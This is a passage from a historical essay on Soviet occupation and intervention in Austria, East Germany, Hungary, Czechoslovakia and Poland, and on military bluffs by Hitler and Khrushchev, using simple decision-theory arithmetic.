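The cabinet discussions also show how a government can face an army it cannot resist and still not give in. Karl Gruber, the foreign minister, said that Austria could not stop the Russians at all if they used force, so w, Austria's chance of winning, was about zero. With an invented war cost of 0.3 and independence at stake (L = 1), giving in would have made sense only if q, the chance that Moscow would use force, exceeded 0.77. Gruber thought Moscow wanted better relations with the West, and he evidently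 put q far lower.

### The State Treaty

Negotiations on a treaty to end the occupation had started in early 1947. A Eurozine survey of the research explains that Moscow was in no hurry, because its troops in Austria gave it a legal reason to keep troops in Hungary and Romania. The two sides came close to agreement in 1949 before Stalin let the talks stall.

Chancellor Julius Raab was willing to accept almost any terms to get Soviet troops out. *The Austrian State Treaty and the International Decision Making Process in 1955* (Stourzh, 2007) reports that he said "I'll swallow everything" in January 1954. After Nikita Khrushchev weakened Molotov's hold on Soviet foreign policy in early 1955, the four occupying powers agreed on terms within weeks. On 15 May they signed the State Treaty, which banned any union with Germany. The Austrian parliament declared permanent neutrality in October, after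 the occupation had ended.

Austria's neutrality benefited Moscow by putting a gap between NATO's northern and southern members. USIA was also close to bankruptcy, and Khrushchev wanted to show the West that he could compromise. Unlike in Iran, the departing army left no client government behind to collapse. The communists won their usual share of the vote in 1956 and soon afterward lost their last seats in parliament.

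### Unwilling or prevented?

Majstorović argues that Moscow never planned or tried to impose a communist dictatorship in Austria. Soviet planners had put the country in a neutral belt between the spheres of influence. Over ten years the Soviets arrested about 2,400 Austrians and executed about 150. They kidnapped or jailed several politicians and officials, but no cabinet minister. Stalin did not invite the Austrian party to join the Cominform.

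Mueller thinks Moscow wanted Austria to become communist, but gradually and without a confrontation. Dimitrov approved the communists' 1945 program as a step toward socialism, and between 1946 and 1955 Moscow provided at least 68.9 million schillings for the party and for "special operations". That support is hard to explain if Stalin had no political aims there. Molotov still regretted the Soviet withdrawal shortly before his death in 1986.

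Mueller's case is stronger, since Austria's low priority explains Stalin's caution without making the money and the programs pointless. The Western armies made a takeover of the whole country too dangerous, but they do not explain why Stalin didn't set up a communist state in his own zone, since he did so in Germany with Western armies across the line.

| | Hungary | Soviet zone of Germany | Soviet zone of Austria |
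|---|---|---|---|
| Western troops elsewhere in the country | No | Yes | Yes |
| Able to survive as a state | Yes | Yes, with about 18 million people | Doubtful, with 1.5 million |
| Social Democrats | Merged with the communists in 1948 | Merged under pressure in 1946 | Stayed independent |
| Result | Communist state | Communist state | Returned to Austria in 1955 |

The size of the zone probably made the difference, along with a national government in Vienna that all four powers had recognized.

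Soviet troops stayed in Austria for ten years, and no communist takeover followed. How strongly this counts against the claim that coercive backing is sufficient for a takeover depends on whether the troops provided such backing. They gave the communists only partial support. Soviet officers protected communist policemen and strikers, but stopped whenever the next step might have meant a clash with the West. A more determined occupier might have succeeded.

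Soviet troops also entered northern Norway in 1944 and the Danish island of Bornholm in 1945, and left both within about a year. These cases are weaker evidence than Austria, because the troops held only remote parts of each country, and Moscow did not use them to put communists in power in Oslo or Copenhagen.

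## Soviet troops in 1953, 1956 and 1968, and the threat of them in Poland in 1981

After communist parties had taken power in Eastern Europe, the Soviet army intervened to preserve communist control in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In East Germany and Hungary, crowds had overwhelmed the local police within about a day. In Czechoslovakia, the party's own leaders had begun to loosen its controls. The Soviet army did not intervene in Poland in 1981, where a Polish general restored the party's control with Polish troops. Historians still argue about whether he was trying to keep the Soviets out or had asked them to come and been refused.

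### East Germany, June 1953

At the end of May 1953 the East German government raised work quotas by 10 percent, which cut many workers' pay. Building workers in East Berlin walked out on 16 June. The government withdrew the increase that day, but on 17 June strikers in hundreds of towns demanded free elections. Strikers controlled Görlitz and Bitterfeld for several hours. The police could not stop them, and the party leaders took refuge at the Soviet headquarters in Karlshorst, on the edge of Berlin.

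At 1 p.m. the Soviets declared martial law in East Berlin. The Soviet commanders, Grechko and Tarasov, reported to Moscow that two mechanized divisions and a tank division were in the city, and that 84 strikers had been killed or wounded across the country. East Germany's barracks police, the forerunner of its army, helped clear the streets. The death toll is disputed. IF DDR (2023), a research group in Berlin, cites a study that counts 34 demonstrators, 7 people sentenced to death, 5 members of the security forces, and prisoners who died in custody. Older estimates go as high as 125.

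Documents published by the National Security Archive (2001) show that the 1953 unrest in East Germany spread further and lasted longer than historians had thought. *East Germany 1953* (Lee Ack, 2023), a Marxist journal article sympathetic to the strikers, argues that only Soviet tanks saved the government from collapse. This is probably right about 17 June itself, since the party leaders were no longer in their offices.

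Walter Ulbricht, the party leader, came out of the revolt stronger. Soviet leaders had been unhappy with him that spring, but removing him now would have looked like a concession to the strikers. Within weeks he had expelled his main rivals from the leadership. He expanded the armed police and set up factory militias. The Soviet Union stopped taking reparations at the end of the year. East Germany had no other revolt on that scale until 1989.

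### Hungary, October–November 1956

In October 1956 Moscow had to decide in the same week whether to use force in Poland and in Hungary. The Polish party had chosen a new leader, Władysław Gomułka, without Soviet approval. On 21 October Nikita Khrushchev told the Presidium, as the Soviet Politburo was then called, that "we should refrain from military intervention", and everyone agreed. The quotation is from the National Security Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium*, a translation of notes by the party official Vladimir Malin. Gomułka kept his party in charge and Poland in the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance.

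Two days later students in Budapest marched in support of the Poles and called for Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, to return as prime minister. State security troops fired on the crowd outside the radio building. Soldiers and arms factory workers gave people weapons. Most of the Hungarian army stood aside, and some units joined the rebels.

That evening the Presidium decided to send in troops. Only Anastas Mikoyan, who knew Hungary best, objected. Békés, in *Introduction*, quotes him as saying, "What can we lose? Let the Hungarians restore order for themselves." Békés considers this the only rational option at the time. Soviet tanks reached Budapest before dawn, but they failed to end the fighting and gave more Hungarians a reason to join it, which supports Békés's view. By 28 October Khrushchev was telling his colleagues that the workers supported the uprising, according to Malin's notes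 for that day.

On 30 October the Presidium agreed to declare that it was ready to negotiate a withdrawal. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium*, even Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, says that Soviet troops should leave Budapest and "if necessary withdraw from Hungary as a whole". Khrushchev described two paths, military occupation or peaceful withdrawal and negotiation. Moscow radio broadcast the declaration that day.

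The next day Khrushchev reversed himself. According to the notes for 31 October, he argued that leaving Hungary would encourage the Americans, the British and the French. British and French planes had just begun bombing Egypt, and he said, "To Egypt they will then add Hungary." He also thought his own party would not accept a retreat. One member, Maksim Saburov, objected that the new discussion was pointless after the previous day's session and that the change would vindicate NATO, but the notes list him among those who agreed. Vyacheslav Molotov said the earlier decision had only been a compromise.

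Nagy declared neutrality on 1 November, a day after the Presidium had decided to invade, although people often blame the declaration for the invasion. He may still have influenced the decision, because on 31 October he was already talking to Soviet envoys about leaving the Warsaw Pact. Mark Kramer, who translated the notes, thinks this could be one reason Khrushchev changed his mind. The Chinese leaders may also have influenced the decision. Their delegate told the Presidium on 30 October that the troops should stay, but most of the evidence suggests that China came to favor intervention only after the Soviet decision.

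At the same session on 31 October, the Presidium chose Hungary's next government. Its members discussed János Kádár and Ferenc Münnich as leaders, and Khrushchev outlined what would follow: "Munnich is appealing to us with a request for assistance." The Soviets secretly flew both men to Moscow the following evening. Kádár, then a minister under Nagy, seems not to have known even on 2 November that he would lead the new government. Soviet officials wrote the appeal in which he announced its formation. Stalin had used much the same method with Otto Kuusinen in Finland, but in Hungary the Soviet army was able to win within a week.

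Soviet officers arrested the Hungarian delegates who were negotiating the withdrawal, and on 4 November more than a dozen divisions attacked. Nagy took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy. According to World History Commons, he and his aides left it on 22 November with a promise of safety, but Soviet security troops seized them and took them to Romania. He was hanged in 1958. According to a study on the National Security Archive site, about 2,000 Hungarians died in the fighting and nearly 200,000 fled the country. Estimates of the number executed range from 229 to 600. About 700 Soviet soldiers died. Kádár led the party until 1988.

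### Czechoslovakia, August 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968. He ended censorship and promised "socialism with a human face". There were no riots, and the party was more popular than it had been for years. But it was giving up its means of controlling the country, and a party congress in September was likely to vote Moscow's allies out of the leadership. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, pressured Dubček all summer to restrain the press and dismiss certain officials. Warsaw Pact troops who had come for exercises in June were slow to leave.

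In early August 1968 five members of the Czechoslovak leadership secretly sent Brezhnev a letter asking him to intervene. The National Security Archive has published it as the "Letter of Invitation". On 17 August Dubček met Kádár at the border. Zdeněk Mlynář, a member of Dubček's leadership, recalled in his memoir *Nightfrost in Prague* (1980) that Kádár asked Dubček almost desperately whether he really did not know what kind of people he was dealing with. Kádár knew the Soviet leadership from experience, because he had come to power in 1956 through a Soviet invasion that followed a promise to withdraw.

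Tens of thousands of Soviet and East European troops crossed into Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, according to *The Prague Spring and the Warsaw Pact Invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968* (Bischof, Karner and Ruggenthaler, 2010), and several hundred thousand were in the country within days. By the morning of 21 August, they held the airports, the ministries and the party headquarters. The defense minister ordered the Czechoslovak army to stay in its barracks. The invaders still killed over a hundred civilians and seriously wounded about 500, according to *Operation Danube Reconsidered*.

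### The government that nobody would join

Moscow had also planned a change of government for that night. Alois Indra and Vasil Biľak, two of the leaders who wanted an invasion, hoped to outvote Dubček in the party's Presidium and then announce that the leadership had asked for help. News of the invasion reached the meeting before they could. The Presidium voted seven to four to condemn the invasion and asked people not to resist. An official in charge of communications shut down the transmitters to keep this statement off the air, but radio staff broadcast it anyway.

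In the early morning, Soviet paratroopers surrounded Dubček in his office. Czechoslovak security men arrested him and several colleagues in the name of a revolutionary government under Indra, although no such government existed. Soviet planes flew the prisoners out of the country.

Working from the Soviet embassy, Indra and his allies spent the next two days trying to form this government. They needed President Ludvík Svoboda to appoint it, and he refused. Svoboda was a general who had fought beside the Red Army in the war, so Moscow could not easily call him a counterrevolutionary. Radio stations kept broadcasting from hidden studios and named people suspected of collaboration, who then denied it. Residents took down street signs so that Soviet patrols would get lost. On 22 August more than a thousand delegates met in a Prague factory for an early party congress and elected a leadership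 that included Dubček but not Indra or Biľak.

In 1956 Kádár could take over a capital in which the Soviet army had just defeated his opponents. In Prague in 1968, the lack of fighting made the military operation easier but the political one harder, because the president, the parliament and the party still existed and all three recognized Dubček. The soldiers could arrest the people whose consent Moscow needed but could not give that consent for them, as Schelling's remark about leading a horse to water suggests.

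### The Moscow Protocol

Svoboda flew to Moscow on 23 August and insisted that the Soviets include Dubček in the talks. Dubček had been their prisoner for two days and was in poor health. The Soviets had intended to replace him, but now they needed his signature. On 26 August the Czechoslovak leaders signed the secret Moscow Protocol. They promised to annul the factory congress, restore control over the press, dismiss officials Moscow disliked, protect those who had supported the invasion and withdraw the matter from the United Nations. Soviet troops were to leave in stages once the situation was normal, and Moscow would judge when that was. Only František Kriegel refused to sign. The Soviets wanted to keep him in Moscow, but his colleagues would not go home without him.

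The published communiqué was vaguer. Papers Past's *Kremlin Gives New Warning To Czechs* reports that within a day a commentator in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, called for decisive action against liberal party members. Another report on Papers Past says that one of the free Czechoslovak radio stations called the agreement a "betrayal and capitulation".

Dubček's choice resembled Hácha's in 1939. The invasion had already happened, he could not reverse it by force, and the Soviets could make the occupation much worse. Signing also seemed to save part of the reforms, which lowered L, the loss from giving in. Unlike Hácha, Dubček had something to bargain with, because Moscow had just failed to find anyone else who could govern. He and his colleagues might have gotten better terms by refusing for longer. But they feared a repeat of Hungary in 1956, and they knew little about the resistance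 at home because most of them had spent the week under guard.

### From Dubček to Husák

When Dubček came home, he gave an emotional speech promising to continue the reforms at a slower pace. It won back part of the public, according to janpalach.cz, a Czech site about the student who burned himself to death in protest the following January. Kriegel lost his post on 6 September, and the directors of state television and radio soon lost theirs. In October the Czechoslovak government signed a treaty that let Soviet troops stay. Dubček was now gradually making the changes that Indra's government was supposed to have made at once.

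On 28 March 1969 the Czechoslovak ice hockey team beat the Soviet Union for the second time in a week. Huge crowds celebrated, and some people wrecked the Prague office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot and attacked Soviet barracks. The Soviet defense minister, Andrei Grechko, who had helped put down the East German revolt, flew in and warned that Soviet troops would act if the Czechoslovak leaders did not restore order. On 17 April Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček as party leader. Husák had supported the reforms in early 1968 and had been in Moscow for the talks that August.

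The Wilson Center's *Inching into and out of the "Prague Spring"* explains that the Soviets left Dubček in office until someone else could win Brezhnev's trust. His colleagues then persuaded him to leave office by appealing to his loyalty to the party. He became chairman of the federal parliament. In August 1969, on the first anniversary of the invasion, Czechoslovak police, militia and soldiers put down demonstrations and killed five people. Dubček signed the emergency law that gave the police wider powers. He lost his seat on the party's Central Committee in January 1970.

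The Soviet army occupied Czechoslovakia in a night, but Moscow took almost eight months to replace the country's leader. The troops mattered throughout, because Grechko's warning would have meant little without them. They also gave Moscow time to find Husák and wear down everyone else. Party officials and Czechoslovak police did most of the remaining work, which the Soviets would have found very hard to do themselves because they did not run the country's press, schools or workplaces.

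### Poland under pressure, 1980–1981

In August 1980, strikes in Gdańsk forced the Polish government to allow an independent trade union, Solidarity, which grew to about ten million members. That October, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo, "We cannot lose Poland," according to Baltic Worlds' *The CPSU Politburo and the Polish Crisis 1980—1981* (2011).

An invasion seemed close in early December 1980. Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer who spied for the CIA, reported that General Wojciech Jaruzelski, then the defense minister, had ordered his ministry to approve a plan for 18 divisions to enter the country. Byrne's *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982* quotes Kukliński as saying that the decision left every Pole who knew of it "very depressed and crestfallen". President Jimmy Carter warned Brezhnev against an invasion.

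No invasion followed. World History Commons notes that when the Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December, they approved only the text of a communiqué. Stanisław Kania, the Polish party leader, later recalled telling Brezhnev privately that Poles would fight. In his account, Brezhnev answered that the troops would not go in for now, but would if complications arose. In an essay in the same collection as Byrne's, Kramer describes a contingency plan for up to fifteen Soviet divisions to arrive under cover of exercises and help Polish forces carry out a crackdown. Such a plan depended on Polish leaders being willing to start the crackdown, and Kania was unwilling.

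Moscow instead kept up the pressure through exercises, letters and visits. In January 1981 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told the Politburo that constant pressure would fail unless "we make clear that we have forces ready". In April Brezhnev agreed that the pressure should continue, but warned his colleagues not to raise tension so much that the Poles gave up. For a year Kania promised decisive measures and did not take them. In October Jaruzelski replaced him.

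### The Politburo meeting of 10 December 1981

By then the Soviet leaders had decided against sending troops. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* records their discussion of 10 December. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said, "We don't intend to introduce troops into Poland." He added that they would not do so even if Solidarity took control, because the Soviet Union had to think first of its own strength and the West was ready with sanctions. Gromyko and Mikhail Suslov, the Politburo's senior ideologist, agreed with him. They all wanted Jaruzelski to impose martial law but were not sure he would. They had just heard that he was extremely nervous and that the Polish leaders wanted about 1.4 billion rubles' worth of goods.

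Jaruzelski declared martial law three days later, in the early hours of 13 December. Polish soldiers and police interned thousands of people, including Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa. On 16 December police shot nine miners dead at the Wujek colliery in Katowice, but no general uprising followed. Soviet officers in Warsaw wrote in a draft telegram to Moscow that the Poles had enough forces to succeed without outside military help.

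### Did Jaruzelski prevent an invasion or ask for one?

Jaruzelski always said that he had imposed martial law as the lesser of two evils, to spare Poland a Soviet invasion. Anatoly Gribkov, the former chief of staff of the Warsaw Pact, contradicted him in 1992, writing that Jaruzelski had repeatedly asked Moscow to guarantee military help in case martial law failed, and that Moscow had refused.

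The best evidence for Gribkov's account comes from General Viktor Anoshkin, an aide to Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander. Anoshkin brought his notebook to a conference near Warsaw in 1997, and Kramer photocopied part of it. Anoshkin wrote on 11 December 1981 that the Soviet ambassador had reported four questions from the Poles (*The Anoshkin Notebook on the Polish Crisis*). One was whether they could count on military assistance, with a note about "the additional sending of troops". The answer was "No troops will be sent."

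That evening Jaruzelski's closest aide, General Florian Siwicki, told Kulikov that Poland might be lost to the Warsaw Pact without Soviet support, and that Jaruzelski could delay the operation by a day at most while waiting for an answer. Kulikov replied, "You do have the forces."

The notebook also contains the line "This is terrible news for us!!" after Ustinov's instruction that no troops would come. Kramer attributes it to Jaruzelski. He may be right, but the published translation has no name beside the line, and the same passage, on a page in Kulikov's handwriting, ends with a question about Jaruzelski's current situation.

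Other witnesses confirm the request. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was in the Politburo in 1981 and admired Jaruzelski, recalled that a senior Polish official telephoned Suslov just before martial law and was shocked to learn that Soviet troops would not act against internal dangers. Jaruzelski's friend and interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, also said Jaruzelski had called Moscow to ask for help and Suslov had refused. In 2009 Poland's Institute of National Remembrance published a Soviet memo in which Jaruzelski tells Kulikov that if unrest spread across the country, "you will have to help us", according to the Krakow Post's *Jaruzelski Wanted Soviet Invasion Says IPN*. Stabroek News' *Poland's Jaruzelski wanted Soviet invasion* (2009) reported that Wałęsa said Jaruzelski should stand trial for treason if the memo proved genuine.

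Jaruzelski answered these charges in an interview with Yelena Vlasenko of Radio Free Europe. He said he had only described to Kulikov how dangerous the situation could become. If he had made martial law conditional on Soviet help, he argued, he would not have declared it after Moscow refused. He also said that part of the Polish army would have fought Soviet troops, and that he might have gotten a bullet in the forehead for inviting them. He thought that if civil war had broken out, the Soviet divisions all around Poland would eventually have come in, whatever Moscow said.

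The Politburo transcript contains some support for Jaruzelski that Kramer's essay leaves out. At the meeting on 10 December, Ustinov said the Poles themselves had asked Moscow not to send troops, and Suslov said they openly opposed it. Suslov also suspected Jaruzelski of making impossible requests so that he could later blame Moscow for refusing them. According to Gribkov himself, the invasion plan still existed in December, and the Soviet leaders never decided whether to use it if martial law collapsed.

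Jaruzelski went ahead without Soviet help, which shows that he did not need a guarantee in the end, but he may still have asked for one. Given the notebook, the memo and the testimony of two of his friends, it is hard to believe that he never did. The documents are less clear about what he wanted. He could have wanted a backup force in case Polish troops lost control, while still fearing an immediate invasion.

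His claim to have prevented an invasion depends on whether he believed the Soviet refusal. If he did, he knew by 11 December that no invasion was coming, and he declared martial law to keep the party in power. But he had some reason to doubt the refusal, because in 1956 Moscow had publicly offered to negotiate a withdrawal from Hungary and then attacked within a week. Fear of an invasion probably influenced him over the previous year, when Moscow was working hard to create that fear. It explains his decision in the last two days less well, because by then he was complaining that the Soviets were keeping their distance.

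### Why the threat was believable

Poles could not read Politburo transcripts, so they had to judge Moscow by what it had done before.

| Crisis | Had the party lost control? | Moscow's earlier promises | Did troops attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1953 | Yes | None | Yes |
| Poland, 1956 | No | None; Soviet tanks moved toward Warsaw | No |
| Hungary, 1956 | Yes | Offered to negotiate a withdrawal | Yes |
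| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Moscow thought so | Signed a statement on respect for sovereignty | Yes |

One could reasonably infer that Moscow sent troops whenever a party lost control, and after 1968 Soviet officials more or less said so. Kemp-Welch explains that they described the sovereignty of socialist states as limited, a position Washington called the Brezhnev Doctrine.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a record can matter. Suppose a government thinks Moscow sends troops either every time a party loses control or half the time, and considers the two equally likely. Its estimate of q, the chance that the army will come, is then 0.75. Three interventions in three such crises are eight times as likely if Moscow always intervenes as if it does so half the time. After seeing them, the government raises the probability that Moscow always intervenes from one half to eight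 ninths, and q rises to about 0.94. In the earlier example, a government that stood to lose everything did better to give in once q exceeded 0.83. It would have refused before the three interventions and given in after them, although the threat and the army were the same.

Jaruzelski knew about Soviet interventions firsthand, because he was Poland's defense minister when Polish troops helped invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. That invasion had followed months of military exercises, so the exercises of 1980 and 1981 looked like preparation for another. Solidarity's advisers thought so too, and urged the union not to challenge the party's rule or the alliance with Moscow. Fear of Soviet troops therefore restrained the opposition as well as pushing the government to act.

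A state's reputation for using force can also outlast its willingness to use it. By late 1981 the Soviet Union was fighting in Afghanistan and could expect both Western sanctions and Polish resistance if it invaded Poland. The Politburo had privately ruled out an invasion, but most Poles still feared one. The threat had become partly a bluff, because Moscow had the strength to invade but did not intend to. Moscow weakened the bluff by telling Jaruzelski that it would not send troops, apparently because it worried more that he would wait for them than that he would stop fearing them.

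In the late 1980s the Soviet leader, Gorbachev, told the East European governments that violence was no longer an option and that they should come to terms with their own people. Jaruzelski was the first to do so, by Kemp-Welch's account. He negotiated with Solidarity, which won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest in June 1989, and Poland had a non-communist prime minister by August. That autumn communist rule collapsed in East Germany and Czechoslovakia while the Soviet soldiers stationed there stayed in their barracks, and the Hungarian party agreed to free elections. Only the government of Romania, which Soviet troops had left in 1958, fought hard to survive, and it fell within days once its own army changed sides. Local police and party officials had run these countries from day to day for forty years, but few were willing to fight for the system once they knew the Soviet army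 would not intervene. In December 1989 most of the bloc's leaders apologized for the invasion of 1968.

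## Bluffs about military strength: the Rhineland, the German air force and Soviet missiles

In 1981 Moscow had the troops to invade Poland but had privately decided against it. A government can also bluff by threatening to use forces it does not have. Hitler did this in the Rhineland in 1936 and with his air force over the next two years, and Nikita Khrushchev did it with long-range missiles from 1957 to 1961. If such bluffs worked as well as real armies, a state could coerce others without paying for soldiers.

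### The Rhineland, March 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from stationing troops in the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. Hitler sent them in on 7 March 1936, five days after issuing the final orders. Watt (1956), in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, writes that only a small group in the war ministry prepared the operation, and that they planned it to look like units returning to their old garrisons.

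About 35,000 men took part in the occupation of the Rhineland, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *German Occupation Rhineland* (1955). Only three battalions crossed to the west side of the Rhine, and the army stayed about eight miles back from the French and Belgian borders. The Anne Frank House's *Hitler's first military action* puts the force at 3,000 soldiers and reports that policemen marched alongside to make it look bigger. The 3,000 figure probably counts only the soldiers who crossed the river.

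Hitler hardly had to exaggerate German strength when he sent troops into the Rhineland, because the French already overestimated it. Their army staff counted Nazi paramilitaries and labor units as soldiers. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Wehrmacht Units Occupy the Demilitarized Rhineland Zone*, the French government overestimated the German force and did not want to act without Britain, although French troops could have stopped the operation quickly.

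Historians disagree about whether Hitler would have retreated. Watt says the troops had orders to withdraw if the French acted, and Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later quoted him as saying that Germany would have had to pull out in disgrace. Others read the military orders as a plan for a fighting retreat to the Rhine. In that case, a French advance would have cleared the west bank easily and then met resistance at the river. Hitler liked to tell people how strong his nerves had been, so his own account is weak evidence. The evidence for a retreat from the west bank is good, but nobody knows what he would have done next.

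Hitler was asking France to accept rather little, so L in the yielding condition was small. The Rhineland was German territory, and many people in Britain saw no reason to fight over it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France valued its security against Germany at 1 and the loss of the demilitarized zone at 0.1, and put its chance of winning a war at 0.6 and the war damage at 0.3. It would then leave the Germans alone if it thought the chance that they would fight was more than one in seven. France might have accepted the move even with an accurate count of the German battalions.

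Nobody tested the bluff. Germany could now fortify its western border, which made it harder for France to help Czechoslovakia two years later.

### The German air force, 1936–1938

In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, which Versailles had also forbidden, and falsely claimed that it was stronger than Britain's. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how the Germans made the claim look true. They repainted Ju 52 transport planes to look like new aircraft with bomb bays and flew them in mass displays, along with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. At air shows they flew a hand-built Dornier 17 bomber that outpaced foreign fighters, but the production model was considerably slower. They also had real aircraft to show. The Heinkel 111 entered service as an airliner with a smoking lounge where the bomb bay would go, and the bomber version soon went into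 mass production.

Germany gave foreign experts personal tours of its air force. Charles Lindbergh, the American aviator, flew German planes and told Allied officials that military action against Germany would be foolhardy. General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, arrived in Berlin on 16 August 1938 to see air bases and factories, according to a photo caption in Oorlogsbronnen's *General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin* (1938). During a flight, a new German fighter sped past his plane. His hosts talked as if it was in mass production, although only prototypes existed. Afterward he warned Paris that the French air force would hardly last a week in a war with Germany, according to Phillips's *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet* (2018).

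The German air force was in much worse shape than he thought, and many of its planes were not ready to fly. In September General Hellmuth Felmy, who was studying an air war against Britain for his superiors, told them they lacked the means for a decisive one.

Britain and France gave up the Sudetenland at Munich six weeks after Vuillemin's arrival. Mihalka (1982) writes in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that deception kept other powers from intervening before Hitler's rearmament could. But much of the fear of air war was older than the tours. Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932, before Hitler took office, that "the bomber will always get through". In March 1938, five months before his visit, Vuillemin warned French ministers that Germany would wipe out his air force in about two weeks. Neville Chamberlain had also given up on Czechoslovakia by then. The French air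 force was in fact weak, so Vuillemin had good reason to worry before he saw any German factories.

The Germans knew about these fears because the British kept discussing them in public, as Gordon points out. Some of the exaggeration also came from people who wanted to resist Hitler. Winston Churchill repeated inflated German figures while arguing for rearmament, and supporters of the Spanish Republic overstated the death toll after German planes bombed Guernica in 1937.

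The factory tours probably made worried people more certain of their fears, and gave those who already wanted a settlement something to cite. According to Gordon, Chamberlain took Lindbergh's assessment with him to Munich. A confident government would have been much harder to frighten this way.

The deception also encouraged Britain to rearm. Mihalka recounts that when the Germans noticed this, they began spreading the idea that their production would only match Britain's, but by then it was rather late to discourage British rearmament. In the summer of 1940, Britain had enough modern, radar-directed fighters to stop the German air force from winning control of the air over southern England.

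### Soviet missiles, 1957–1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could reach the United States, in August 1957. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These successes gave Khrushchev a real technical lead to exaggerate. He soon told an American reporter that Soviet missiles could not be stopped, and proposed a peaceful contest "just like a rifle-shooting match", according to Time's *Shooting Match*. In February 1959 he announced that the country had organized mass production of ICBMs. By that November he said it had enough rockets and warheads to wipe all its probable opponents from the face of the earth.

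In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), a study for the American research organization RAND, Horelick and Rush treated such claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. They compared what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. Mihalka, who takes many of his examples from their study, notes that the Soviets had tried something similar with bombers in 1955, when they flew twenty-nine past the reviewing stand at an air display. By later estimates, only about ten were operational at the time.

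American analysts initially accepted Khrushchev's claim about mass production as fact. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the projections that American intelligence approved in February 1960 with later counts of Soviet ICBM launchers:

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Intelligence agencies' projection | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
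| US Air Force's projection | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Khrushchev's boasts only partly explain the error. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so the analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and could not hold its fuel for long, and the Soviet leadership had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. The American armed services also disagreed about the numbers in ways that suited their interests. Senator John F. Kennedy used the supposed "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, his figures came from intelligence estimates that the agencies later lowered.

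The Americans could not easily check. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960 as it flew to photograph suspected launch sites.

### What the missiles bought Khrushchev in Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to sign a German peace treaty and leave West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. If they refused, he would sign a treaty with East Germany alone, and East Germany could then try to force them out. *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)* (Zubok, 1993), which draws on Soviet archives, concludes that the ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". Khrushchev was afraid that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and large numbers of East Germans were leaving for the West through Berlin. Soviet missiles gave him a way to press his demands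 but were probably not his reason for making them.

Khrushchev undercut the threat himself. Soon after the ultimatum, a KGB officer passed Vice President Richard Nixon a note reading "Don't worry about Berlin." In January 1959 Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan told President Dwight Eisenhower that the Soviets did not want to fight over the city. The deadline passed, and Khrushchev got an invitation to the United States, which he had badly wanted.

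He renewed the ultimatum after meeting Kennedy, by then president, in Vienna in June 1961. Before the meeting, Khrushchev had told his colleagues there was a "more than 95 percent chance that there won't be a war". Radchenko (2021), who quotes this in *The Berlin Crisis, Ukraine, and the 5 Percent Problem*, thinks the remaining 5 percent held him back. In August East Germany closed the border around West Berlin, first with barbed wire and then with a wall. This stopped the refugees, but the Western troops stayed.

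Under the yielding condition, even such a small chance could matter. If nobody could win a nuclear war, and it would do 20 times as much damage as losing everything at stake in Berlin, then a 5 percent chance of war is about as bad as losing it all. For the same reason, a handful of Soviet missiles was enough to make the Americans careful. The Soviets also had medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe.

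By then American intelligence was uncovering the bluff. In August 1960 an American satellite had brought back the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Better photographs that summer supported his account, and on 21 September American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. In an interview published by the National Park Service, Khrushchev's son later recalled that they had about six missiles.

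Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH years later that the Pentagon had realized by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. He said so publicly on 21 October, in a speech to business leaders that Kennedy had approved. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could by striking first. He did not mention satellites. But he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to take Kremlin boasts at face value, according to Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*.

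Gilpatric recalled that one purpose of the speech was to deal with the trouble over access to Berlin (American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986)). Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a German treaty four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that decision.

### Conditions for a successful bluff

| | Rhineland, 1936 | German air force, 1938 | Soviet missiles, 1957–61 |
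|---|---|---|---|
| Real strength | A growing army, mostly east of the Rhine | Modern bombers, many not ready to fly | A working ICBM, and missiles that could hit Europe |
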